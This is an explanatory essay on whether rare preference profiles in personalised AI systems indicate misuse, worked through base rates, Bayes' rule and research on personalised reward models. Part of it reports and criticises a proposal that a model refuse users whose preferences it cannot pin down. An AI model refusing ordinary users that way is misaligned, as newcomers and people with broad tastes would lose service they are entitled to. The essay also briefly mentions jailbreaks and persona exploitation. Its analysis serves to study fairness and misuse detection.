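# Rare user preferences as a sign of misuse, and the risk to minority users

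## What is a rare preference profile, and why might it signal risk?

A preference profile is an estimate of what one user likes, and many online services build them. A film site uses star ratings, a shop uses purchases, and an AI chatbot uses the answers a person picks or the conversation itself. Services build profiles mainly to personalise what they offer, though some researchers have suggested also using them for security. A user with a rare profile, one very unlike everyone else's, might mean harm, and software could flag that user for attention. But people with uncommon faiths, languages, tastes or circumstances also have unusual profiles.

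Suppose an AI writing assistant has 10,000 users (the figures are invented). It sometimes shows a user two drafts and records which one the user picks. One user plans to commit fraud by posing as a bank's security department. He keeps choosing drafts that sound official, press the reader to act today, and leave out any advice to call the bank first. Another user belongs to a small religious community, and fifty of its members use the assistant. She chooses drafts that use an old-fashioned form of address, never suggest a loan at interest, and defer to the elders where most people would want the options laid out. Few other users share either person's preferences.

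Outlier detection finds data points that differ from most of the others, usually without any labelled examples of wrongdoing. It typically gives each point an outlier score, which is higher for less typical points. Suppose the assistant gives a profile a score of 1 if only one user in ten has a profile at least as unusual, 2 if only one in a hundred does, and 3 if only one in a thousand does. The fraudster and the believer both score 3, so a service that flags every profile above some cut-off will flag either both of them or neither.

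Their profiles differ a good deal, but the score measures only how far each one is from most users' profiles, not in which direction. To know that the fraudster's profile differs in a bad direction, someone must already know what a fraudster's choices look like or check what he has asked the assistant to write. His requests are a conduct signal, which is evidence about what a user did or asked for, regardless of how common or rare that user's tastes are.

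A statistical model can represent unusual taste and malice separately. *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference* (2021) describes a simulated film-rating site where each user has a hidden taste and a separate hidden yes-or-no value for being malicious. The method uses the ratings to estimate the probability that a given user is malicious, averaging over possible tastes. This is much better than asking how odd the user is. But it works only because the researchers specified beforehand that malicious users push up the rating of one target film, whereas a plain outlier score includes no account of malice.

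### The numbers behind a flag

Suppose that 20 of the assistant's 10,000 users are malicious, and that the service flags the 100 users who score 2 or more. Five of those 100 are malicious.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all users who are malicious | 20 of 10,000, or 0.2% |
| Flag rate | Share of a group that the detector marks as suspicious | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
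| False positive rate | Share of innocent users whom the detector flags | 95 of 9,980, or about 0.95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged users who are malicious | 5 of 100, or 5% |

*FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) requires, as a minimum standard, that precision be higher than the base rate, since otherwise the service would do as well by drawing names at random. The detector above passes easily, with precision 25 times the base rate, but it misses 15 of the 20 malicious users. Although its false positive rate is below 1%, there are so many innocent users that 19 out of every 20 people it flags have done nothing wrong.

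Flag rates can also differ sharply between groups. If the 100 flagged users include 15 of the fifty believers, all 15 of them innocent, then the believers' flag rate is 30%, compared with about 0.85% for everyone else. The overall rate of 1% doesn't show this difference.

### Statistical, societal and viewpoint minorities

A statistical minority is anything rare in a dataset, whatever the reason. It can include the fraudster and a user whose toddler has been pressing the buttons. A societal minority is a smaller group of people who differ from the majority in, for example, ethnicity, religion, language or sexuality. A viewpoint minority is people who share an uncommon opinion or taste, whatever group they come from. A member of the country's largest church who wants every answer in rhyming couplets is in a viewpoint minority but not a religious one. The believer is in all three kinds of minority.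 But 35 of the 50 members of her community went unflagged, and some of them presumably like the same drafts as everybody else.

Outlier detectors search for statistical minorities. Shekhar and his co-authors argue that people deploy them hoping that outliers are risky, but that the detectors also flag members of societal minorities because those groups are small by definition. They simulated two groups to show the effect of group size alone. As they made one group larger relative to the other, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and so did the rate at which the detector flagged its members compared with the larger group's.

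Similarly, in one collection of face photographs that *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examines, African Americans made up less than 15% of the pictures but many of the outliers. The paper conjectures that a neural network with limited capacity for encoding faces uses it for the features of the more common ones. In the paper's other example, groups whose members wore many different styles of hat were also over-represented among the outliers, though hats were irrelevant to the task.

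Deleting the column marked "religion" or "ethnicity" does not solve this. *Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) points out that location, income and occupation may carry much of the same information. In the assistant's case, the choice of drafts carries it, so the believer's faith makes her profile unusual even though nobody told the system what her faith was.

Which people count as rare also depends on the dataset. P and Abraham imagine records that are 75% male and 25% female, as at a technical college, where women are a statistical minority even though they are not a small minority of the population. If the similarity measure also rates people of the same gender as more alike, a woman's nearest neighbours in the data will include many men, who are further from her, so she will get a higher outlier score than an equally unusual man. The opposite can happen when designers tune the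 similarity measure for the main groups only, because members of a very small group can then end up packed closely together. A detector that flags people with few close neighbours will miss the whole group, including any member who should be flagged. Belonging to a societal minority therefore does not determine whether a person will look like an outlier, though the usual worry is that minorities are flagged too often.

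### The case for looking at rarity

One good reason to want a detector that flags rare preferences is that confirmed cases of misuse are scarce. The ordinary way to train software to recognise misuse is to show it many such cases alongside harmless ones. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do seldom cover every form an anomaly can take. The usual remedy is to learn what normal data look like and treat departures from that pattern as suspect.

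A second reason rarity might signal risk comes from computer security. Signature-based systems compare incoming traffic with the known patterns of particular attacks. Gates and Taylor (2006) explain in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that somebody has to carry out an attack before anyone can write a signature for it. A new scam has no signature, but it may still look unusual, so a detector that models only ordinary behavior has some chance of flagging it on the first day. Banks rely on this when they query an abnormally expensive purchase, and most customers welcome these checks.

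Personalised AI adds another reason to treat rare preferences as a possible sign of risk, because a system that adapts to its users will adapt to the bad ones too. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a method that uses a handful of one person's choices to infer a probability distribution over what that person wants. A reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons to predict which AI answers they prefer, then makes its predictions for that person. The aim was to serve people whose preferences are lost in averaging. In an appendix on social impact, they write that some differences between users, such as those between collectivist and individualist cultures, reflect "divergent but equally valid perspectives". But they worry that a personalised model might flatter its users or align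 itself with adversarial ones, and ask how to detect when it should fall back on more universal values. They suggest, among other things, that the distribution over users "could allow us to identify low probability or rare behavior".

The original proposal is a single clause in a list of ideas for future work, and Poddar and colleagues did not test it. The users in their language experiments were simulated, two or four types at a time, and differed in such things as whether they ranked answers by helpfulness or by honesty. None was malicious. They also suggest that a model should refuse to answer when its uncertainty about a user cannot be reduced, but uncertainty is different from rarity. A newcomer who has made two choices has an uncertain profile and may turn out to be entirely typical. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports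 that when preference data are sparse, the method can end up ignoring its user-specific part and using one reward for everybody, in which case its profiles would not be worth scoring for rarity.

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) addresses the same danger without using rarity. It trains models to tailor answers to a persona, a short description of what a user seems to be like. It found that its system treated every persona as harmless, so an adversary could use one to extract inaccurate or biased text. One of its proposed remedies is to flag potentially harmful personas before the model uses them. This differs from flagging rare personas, because a persona could easily be rare but harmless, or common but harmful.

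Labels may be scarce at first, but even a small number of labelled outliers can greatly improve detection, according to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023). The argument from scarce labels is therefore strongest in the first weeks of a new kind of abuse and weakens as investigators confirm more cases.

### Why rarity is not wrongdoing

The main objection is an old one in computer security. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage", reasoning that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally. Gates and Taylor observe that much later work also assumed the reverse, that abnormal use is malicious. This doesn't follow, because even if most intruders use a computer oddly, it may be that hardly any of the people who use it oddly are intruders. Gates and Taylor thought the assumption had been reasonable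 for a single machine in 1987 but no longer held on modern networks, where many strange events are harmless and many attacks look normal. They add that "malicious" has no fixed meaning. File-sharing, for example, might break the rules of a military network but be ordinary at a university.

Ruff and colleagues use a collection of cat pictures to illustrate two kinds of rarity. A dog in the collection comes from a different population, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an unusual member of the right one. On the writing assistant, the fraudster is like the dog and the believer is like the LaPerm. Some specialists call the dog an anomaly and the LaPerm an outlier, but the methods for finding them are essentially the same, because both lie where data are sparse. Formally, a point *x* counts as anomalous when *p*(*x*) ≤ *τ*, where *p* is the probability density of normal behaviour and *τ*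 is a threshold that the designer picks. The formula does not take into account intent or where the point came from.

An outlier may not look unusual. A dog with the right fur can resemble a given cat, pixel by pixel, more closely than some breeds of cat resemble each other. People who intend misuse can deliberately make their preferences look normal. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023), which studies recommendation systems, assumes that corrupted users copy the preferences of normal users most of the time and misbehave only occasionally. A fraudster who knows that the assistant scores preference profiles can choose the popular drafts for a month. A believer with rare tastes has no reason to disguise them, and would probably resent having to. Screening by rarity may therefore catch careless offenders, miss careful ones, and flag honest people with unusual preferences.

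A rule about conduct treats the pair differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes that models adapt freely to a user's preferred tone, length and format, adapt with safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep the same limits on content that harms third parties whatever the user prefers. Under that rule, the assistant declines to write the fake bank letter and writes the believer's letter in the style she likes, without needing to know how rare either user's preferences are.

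### What can follow a flag

How much a mistaken flag matters depends on what the service does next. Roughly in order of severity, it might do any of these:

- Have a member of staff look at the account. The user may never find out.
- Send a warning or ask for proof of identity. Ruff and colleagues mention the business traveller who only wants to check e-mail from a hotel and sets off a login alert.
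- Stop adapting to the user, or refuse some requests.
- Leave the user's ratings and comparisons out of the data that train the next model.
- Charge more, or make the person wait. P and Abraham mention dearer car insurance for people with unusual travel patterns, and detailed checks at airport immigration.
- Close the account.
- Report the user to the police. Where police forces run the detector themselves, a flag can lead directly to a stop and search.

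Exclusion from training data is the easiest of these to overlook, since no one gets a notice about it. Statisticians have long removed outliers as probable noise before analysis, and there is a mathematical case for doing the same in AI training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents a population by a set of reward functions instead of a single one, and proves that a set without extreme outliers can still match people's divided preferences almost as well. That match is averaged over everyone, so the loss is small because it falls on the few people left out.

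Reviewing each of the assistant's 100 flags for five minutes would take a little over eight hours and find five fraudsters, which many companies would consider a reasonable use of a day. If the company closed all 100 accounts instead, 95 innocent people would lose theirs, including 15 from one community of fifty.

Even the mild option can have lasting effects. Shekhar and his co-authors warn that organisations often use reviewed cases as labelled examples to train the next detector. Reviewers find more misuse where they look more, and when their time is limited they look less at the majority. For the writing assistant, 15% of the case files would concern a community that makes up 0.5% of users.

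## How are users' preferences inferred and scored for rarity?

The writing assistant must build a profile of a user's preferences, usually from a short record of choices between two drafts, before it can flag that profile. An ordinary reward model can learn from such records, but it doesn't distinguish between users.

### One reward model for everybody

An ordinary reward model assigns each answer a number, its reward, and converts the gap between two rewards into a probability. The conversion follows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

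*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Here *r*(A) is the reward of answer A. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. Only the lead matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as rewards of 50 and 0. Developers train the model by adjusting its rewards until the formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible.

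The formula allows for careless choices but assumes that everyone has the same underlying taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of a group in which 60% want direct answers and 40% want caveats. The formula best fits their choices when the direct answer's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4, which gives every member a 60% chance of picking the direct answer. If each person always picks the same way, that prediction is wrong for everyone. Because direct answers score higher, a chatbot trained to earn the highest possible reward will give them every time, and the 40% who want caveats will be ignored just as a single person would be.

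Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured this on a dataset with eight simulated users. They counted a user as a minority if a majority vote of all eight would match that user's choices less than half the time. The vote matched one user's choices only 33% of the time, so guessing the opposite would have been more accurate. The shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate reward model for each user succeeded. But separate models need far more comparisons than most people will ever supply. The problem also varies widely between datasets. Among five people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts, the majority vote matched each person's choices at least 81% of the time, so personalisation has much less to add.

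### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) keeps a single reward model but gives it an extra input, a hidden user variable *z*. This variable is a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes one user's choices differ from another's.

1. The user compares a few pairs of answers. In the language experiments this meant between one and eight pairs.
2. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a smaller network, the encoder, combines all the user's comparisons into an estimate of *z*. The estimate is a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread, because many values of *z* could explain the same eight choices.
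3. During training, a penalty grows as this distribution moves away from a prior, which is the distribution that the system assumes for a user who has not yet chosen anything.
4. The system draws a value of *z* from the user's distribution and feeds it to the reward model together with a new answer. The reward is now *r*(A, *z*), so the same answer can earn a high reward for one user and a low one for another.

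The Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was, with *r*(A, *z*) in place of *r*(A). Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over users:

log *P*(recorded choice | *z*) − *β* × KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

In the second term, *q* is the encoder's distribution for the user, *p* is the prior, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The first term favours profiles that predict what the user chose, and the second penalises profiles that are far from the prior. The encoder can produce a profile for a new user from a handful of comparisons, without retraining.

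Using Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, Poddar and colleagues reported that their method predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, against 47.2% for a shared reward model. They tested it on the simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, so a shared model could do little better than chance. The gap therefore shows that, in a single training run, the encoder could distinguish two sharply different types. With four simulated types and an older model, GPT-2, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

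They also tested what happens when users answer carelessly, by reversing some of the comparisons the encoder received. With a quarter of them reversed, the method still beat the shared model. With half reversed, the comparisons contained no information about the user and the advantage vanished. Longer lists of comparisons made the method less sensitive to reversals. These reversals were random, though, and a person who falsifies feedback on purpose can choose which answers to falsify.

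### Users as lists of weights

A simpler design gives each user a short list of weights. The system learns a small number *K* of reward functions that all users share, and a user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of them:

*r*ᵤ = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ

On the writing assistant, *φ*₁ might measure how formal a draft is and *φ*₂ how strongly it urges the reader to act. A user's profile is the list of weights. Engineers call this a low-rank model because a table of every user's reward for every answer would contain only *K* independent patterns. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups such models with variational preference learning because both reduce a person's tastes to a small hidden structure.

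The rules for the weights affect which tastes a profile can show. One well-known version, LoRe, allows no negative weights and requires each user's weights to add up to one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights and split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal departure from it. In a test on 60 synthetic users who often disagreed, with only one shared reward function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices and the newer method predicted 89%. A user who dislikes what others like needs a negative weight, which LoRe does not allow.

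The choice of shared functions can also hide users with rare preferences. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* argues that a system can learn the directions in which preferences vary only if the preferences of the population it learns from reveal those directions. If fifty users in 10,000 care about old-fashioned forms of address, training may well use all *K* functions for more common concerns. The believer's weights would then look ordinary, and she would keep getting drafts she dislikes.

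### From a profile to an outlier score

None of these methods produces an outlier score by itself, but textbook statistics can supply one. Take the two weights above, for formality and for pressure, and rescale them so that each averages 0 across users with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that people who like formal drafts tend to dislike pushy ones, with a correlation of −0.6. The natural measure of how unusual a profile is, called the Mahalanobis distance, takes that correlation into account:

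*d*² = (*w* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*w* − *μ*)

Here *w* is the user's list of weights, *μ* is the population average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. With the invented figures above, the formula becomes *d*² = (*x*² + 1.2*xy* + *y*²) / 0.64, where *x* is the weight on formality and *y* the weight on pressure. If the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population, the share of users at least as unusual as a given person is exp(−*d*²/2). The table shows the results for the fraudster, the believer and an accountant who likes sober letters. The last column is the outlier score from the earlier example, which rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

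| User | Formality | Pressure | Straight-line distance from average | *d*² | Share at least as unusual | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 1.7 | −1.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 16% | 0.8 |
| Fraudster | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 14.5 | 0.07% | 3.1 |
| Believer | 3.4 | −3.4 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 0.07% | 3.1 |

The accountant and the fraudster are the same straight-line distance from the average. Neither of the fraudster's preferences is remarkable on its own, since about one user in 22 likes formality at least as much as he does, but the combination is rare. The believer differs from the average in the usual direction, but by much more. The fraudster and the believer get identical scores for different reasons, and whether either score is evidence of malice is a separate question.

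There is also a technical reason to use the covariance. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one can blend the shared reward functions into new ones and adjust every user's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. This changes the straight-line distances between users, so a score based on them would depend on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance, does not change.

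The other common approach is to estimate population density, or how closely users are packed around each point, and give high scores to profiles in sparse areas. For a single bell-shaped cloud this ranks people exactly as *d*² does, but the rankings differ when users form clusters. Suppose half the users want very short answers and half want very long ones, forming groups centered at −2 and +2 on some scale, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone at 0 matches the average perfectly and gets the lowest possible distance score, yet the density there is about 1,500 times lower than in the middle of either group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes a related point about reward models, that the average can fall where there are no actual users. Density scoring has its own difficulty with small groups. The believer's community might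 get its own cluster in a model that allows many, but probably not in one that allows three, so her score could depend on a limit that was set without her in mind.

Real profiles are also much longer than two numbers. In the Llama2-7B experiment, *z* had 1,024 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries, and data from 10,000 users would give only rough estimates of them. For the helpfulness and honesty data, Poddar and colleagues set *β* to zero, so nothing in training drew the profiles towards the prior, and a low density under the prior would not have meant that a user was rare. A designer would instead have to estimate the population's distribution from the profiles after training.

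### What researchers have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a detailed method for flagging users of AI systems because their preferences are rare, and even passing suggestions appear to be few. The closest is Poddar and colleagues' clause about rare behaviour. They give no formula or cut-off, and they do not suggest suspending or reporting anyone. In the same passage, they offer an alternative that does not require judging the user, in which the system's designer lists topics on which the model will not personalise.

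They also suggest refusing when uncertainty about a user cannot be reduced. This is meant to counter jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between two aims, such as being helpful and being harmless, and an uncertain reward can be a sign of such a conflict.

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* suggests using classifiers to detect harmful personas. These could judge a persona by its content, without counting how many people share it, because each persona is written in plain English, such as a statement that the user is direct and prefers concise sources. Three doctoral students rated 80 personas that language models had inferred from people's choices. They judged that the personas behind less popular answers applied to fewer users but were about as plausible and harmless as the others. However, the researchers had already removed answers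 marked as unsafe, partly because those led to personas of people who, for instance, like misleading others. The ratings therefore describe rare preferences that remain after screening for harm, and a live service would have to do that screening itself.

The film-rating method in *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference* looks for people who misrepresent their motives or identity to promote or demote content. It does not target rarity either, and an honest user with unusual tastes does not meet that definition.

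### Whether the profiles mean anything

An outlier score is only as good as the profile it is based on, and variational preference learning sometimes ends up ignoring *z*. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder produces the same distribution for every user. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) examines how it happens. The training formula makes collapse easy because it does not penalize a profile identical to the prior, and the reward model can often predict fairly well from the answers alone.

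The researchers showed the effect by inventing an opposite for each user, who made the reverse of every choice the user made. The opposite's profile was a mirror image of the user's in a healthy training run, but identical to it in a collapsed one. A detector using the collapsed profiles could not have told the two apart.

With four simulated types of user, the method collapsed at every penalty weight tested, so an outlier detector would have found no unusual users. Its accuracy with a small Llama 3.2 model was 57.03%, against 57.07% for a shared reward model. With two types, 88% of the numbers in the profile varied from user to user at one setting, but accuracy was 62.37%, against 62.25% for the shared model. A detector could have found many unusual users in those profiles, but the ways they were unusual would have indicated almost nothing about their preferences.

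That 62% is hard to reconcile with the 76% of 2024, since both came from data about helpfulness and honesty. The tests probably differed in difficulty. A shared model could hardly reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed about everything, which suggests that the later data included pairs on which they agreed. The penalty was also switched off in the 2024 run. To prevent collapse, the 2026 paper proposes training the encoder to give opposite users mirror-image profiles. This raised accuracy on the four-type data to 61.6%, so collapse can be avoided, at least with simulated users.

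Results for real people are more discouraging. Eldagla and colleagues tested their low-rank method on PRISM, which holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and on Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. In a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, removing everyone's personal adjustments to the shared weights changed prediction accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. On both datasets, a randomly chosen stranger's profile predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own. More data did not help either, as even the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each showed no benefit.

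The researchers tested whether the method can detect individual tastes by planting some. On synthetic users, a person's own profile beat a stranger's by about 40 percentage points, and adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong individual preferences in a form it can represent. It may still miss weaker ones, or ones that its underlying language model encodes differently, and the result does not show that real people lack individual tastes. Even on synthetic users, the method matched only about half of them to the right profile, which would be a poor basis for closing anyone's account.

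*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more hopeful results. Its method also uses weights on shared reward functions, but it measures the uncertainty in each user's estimate and gives uncertain estimates less influence during training. On PRISM it predicted 61.8% of choices, against 60.1% for a shared model and 59.2% for variational preference learning. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, the figures were 95.3%, 90.4% and 86.6%, in the same order. The gain over the shared model on real people, less than two points, is useful for choosing a better answer, but most of what a person will choose remains unexplained.

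All these methods will probably perform worse with real users than with simulated ones, partly because simulated users never change their minds. Dong and colleagues estimate that if real people were asked the same thing twice, their consistency would probably not exceed 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A person's preferences also shift with the task. Someone who normally enjoys long, speculative answers may want three plain sentences when a child has a fever, and a profile based on that evening would be very different from their usual one.

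### How sparse data distorts rarity

A short record can make an unusual person look average, or an average person look unusual, depending on how the system fills in missing information. Suppose that users' true weights on formality have a standard deviation of 1, and that each comparison measures a user's weight with a random error of standard deviation 2. The assistant flags anyone whose estimated weight is more than 3 away from the average. Using the true weights, it would flag about 0.3% of users.

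If newcomers have made two comparisons each and the assistant averages each newcomer's two readings, the errors widen the spread of the estimates to a standard deviation of 1.73, and about 8% of newcomers land beyond the cut-off. Nearly all of that 8% are ordinary people who happened to make two odd choices. Eldagla and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fitted personal weights to new users from five comparisons. The personal weights fitted noise, so accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared weights alone.

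A cautious statistician would instead pull each estimate towards the population average, more strongly when there is less data. With two comparisons and the figures above, the best estimate is one third of the user's average reading. Hardly any new users then pass the cut-off, but a very unusual user, with a true weight of 3.6, gets an estimate of about 1.2 and looks ordinary. The penalty in variational preference learning has a similar effect, and collapse is the extreme case, where every user's estimate is at the centre.

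It helps to separate the estimate of a user's preferences from its uncertainty, as Lee and colleagues do. They compare two PRISM users whose choices were equally consistent. One had made 19 comparisons and the other three, and the method gave the second a much wider distribution. It also gave a wider distribution to a user whose ten choices ranged over five styles than to one whose ten choices fell into two. Uncertainty therefore reflects varied taste as well as scarce data. A rule that refuses service to users whose preferences are uncertain would affect newcomers, and it would affect those with broad tastes for longer than those with narrow ones.

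The natural correction when scoring rarity is to judge each raw estimate against the combined spread of the population and of the error in that estimate. A newcomer whose two readings average 3 is then only 1.73 standard deviations from the centre, which is not unusual. The correction protects ordinary newcomers, but it also means that users with rare tastes take longer to identify. In this example, a user whose true weight is 3.6 would typically need about ten comparisons before the corrected distance passed 3, assuming a single taste that never changes.

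## When is rarity evidence of bad intent?

Suppose the writing assistant's profiles are accurate, and the fraudster and the believer really are as unusual as their identical scores imply. Whether such a score is evidence of malice depends on how often malicious users have profiles like these compared with how often innocent users do. Bayes' rule combines those two frequencies with the base rate of malicious users, and is easiest to follow in terms of odds.

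If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the odds that a randomly chosen user is malicious are 1 to 999. Evidence about the user multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence for a malicious user divided by its probability for an innocent one. If a profile is ten times as common among malicious users as among innocent ones, the odds become 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. If it is equally common in both groups, the odds stay at 1 to 999, however rare the profile is.

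In symbols, with *π* for the base rate and *x* for the profile:

*P*(malicious | *x*) / *P*(innocent | *x*) = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*p*(*x* | malicious) / *p*(*x* | innocent)]

This is just a matter of counting. Malicious users with profile *x* make up *π* × *p*(*x* | malicious) of the population, innocent users with the same profile make up (1 − *π*) × *p*(*x* | innocent), and dividing one by the other gives the odds. Adding them gives *p*(*x*), the overall frequency of the profile, so the probability of malice is:

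*P*(malicious | *x*) = *π* × *p*(*x* | malicious) / *p*(*x*)

An outlier detector estimates only the denominator of this fraction, *p*(*x*). Rarer profiles have a smaller *p*(*x*), which raises the probability of malice if the numerator stays the same, but the numerator may shrink too. The fraudster's and the believer's profiles have the same *p*(*x*) but differ in *p*(*x* | malicious), which nobody can estimate from unlabelled profiles without assuming something about malicious users.

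### The even-spread assumption

If malicious users were spread evenly over all possible profiles, *p*(*x* | malicious) would be the same for every profile, and the rarest profile would always be the most suspicious. Ranking profiles by rarity would then find malicious users at least as fast as any other ranking.

Many detectors depend on this assumption, though their designers never state it. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) begins with the common definition of anomalies as points that are "not concentrated". It points out that data can be concentrated only relative to some reference distribution, and that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform one, in which regions of equal size are equally probable. Ruff and colleagues describe this as a default, uninformative assumption about anomalies, and add that a more specific assumption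 can improve detection if it is correct.

Steinwart and colleagues show how the reference distribution matters by turning outlier detection into a classification problem. Take the real users, add artificial ones drawn from the reference distribution, and train a classifier to separate the two. Let *s* be the real users' share of the mixture, and *h*(*x*) the number of times denser the real users are than the reference at profile *x*. The probability that someone with that profile is real is:

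*s* *h*(*x*) / [*s* *h*(*x*) + 1 − *s*]

This equals one half when *h*(*x*) = (1 − *s*)/*s*, so choosing a cut-off for rarity means choosing a ratio of artificial users to real ones. If the artificial users stand for malicious people, the real ones stand for innocent people, and 0.1% of people are malicious, the cut-off is 1/999. A profile is then more likely malicious than innocent only where innocent users are less than about a thousandth as dense as they would be if spread evenly. A service that flags its rarest 1% because its staff can review that many has not based its cut-off on this ratio.

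Whether a spread is even also depends on the units. Suppose users typically want letters of 300 words, and that on a logarithmic scale the people who want 30 words and those who want 3,000 are equally rare. On a scale of plain word counts, the density around 3,000 is a hundred times lower than around 30, because the same logarithmic step covers a hundred times as many words there. A density detector that uses plain word counts might therefore flag only the people who like long letters, even though neither scale is more correct for detecting malice.

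When a profile has many traits, assuming that malicious users are spread evenly across the possible values makes a detector look much more effective than it is. Suppose a profile has ten weights, each between −5 and 5, and nearly all innocent users fall between −2 and 2 on every weight. If malicious users were spread evenly, only about one in 10,000 would fall in that range on all ten, so the detector could catch almost all of them. But a fraudster presumably likes correct spelling and sensible paragraphs as much as anyone else, and his aim makes him unusual in a few respects at most.

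People with the same aim may also have similar profiles, which makes those profiles less rare. Suppose 500 users of a large service have the fraudster's profile and 400 of them are malicious, while 50 have the believer's profile and none of them is malicious. The believer's profile is a tenth as common, so the detector ranks it as more suspicious. A large enough group of malicious users may not look rare. Gates and Taylor cite one day's logs from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which 138 outside machines scanning for targets made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. They suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that anomaly detection on such networks should look for the legitimate traffic.

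Ruff and colleagues use the term "group anomaly" for a set of points that is anomalous taken together, even if each point is normal by itself. Finding one means looking for users who are suspiciously similar to each other, which is almost the opposite of looking for a user who resembles nobody else.

Malicious users may also imitate the majority. If they do it perfectly, *p*(*x* | malicious) matches the majority's distribution, and their profiles are no help in telling them apart from ordinary users. How closely real attackers match the majority is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from recommender systems.

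### A million users

A larger invented example shows the effect of a minority. A service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are malicious and 20,000 belong to an innocent minority with unusual preferences.

| Group | Users | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Innocent minority | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Other innocent users | 979,000 | 0.5% | 4,895 |
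| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 13,195 |

Of the 13,195 users the detector flags, 300 are malicious, a precision of about 2.3%. That is about 23 times the base rate of 0.1%, so rarity is evidence of bad intent here, but nearly 98% of the flagged users are innocent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The detector flags 30% of malicious users and 1.29% of innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 23, and a flag raises the odds that a user is malicious from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 43.

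The minority is 2% of users but 62% of the innocent people flagged. If the detector flagged innocent minority users at the same 0.5% rate as other innocent users, the likelihood ratio would be 60 and precision would be 5.7%. Having 20,000 users with uncommon tastes therefore makes the detector much worse at identifying malicious users, apart from how it affects the minority.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in software that looks for AI agents acting on an attacker's instructions. One detector ranked a random attack above a random innocent case about 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision also depended on which innocent cases the test included. It was 11.7% if they were all ordinary, and 3.9% if they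 were all "hard negatives", a class of innocent cases that the detector flagged more often.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 analysis of tools that predict violent re-offending, gives the ratio that a flag needs in order to reach a given precision. As *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) puts the problem, a flag must be extremely selective to be right even half the time when the outcome is rare:

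required likelihood ratio = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [(1 − *π*) / *π*]

At a base rate of 1%, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50% precision. In the million-user example, the detector needs a ratio of 999 but has 23. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, has an estimated ratio of only 4.3 in Broward County, Florida, but the base rate there is 17.3%, which implies a precision of about 47%.

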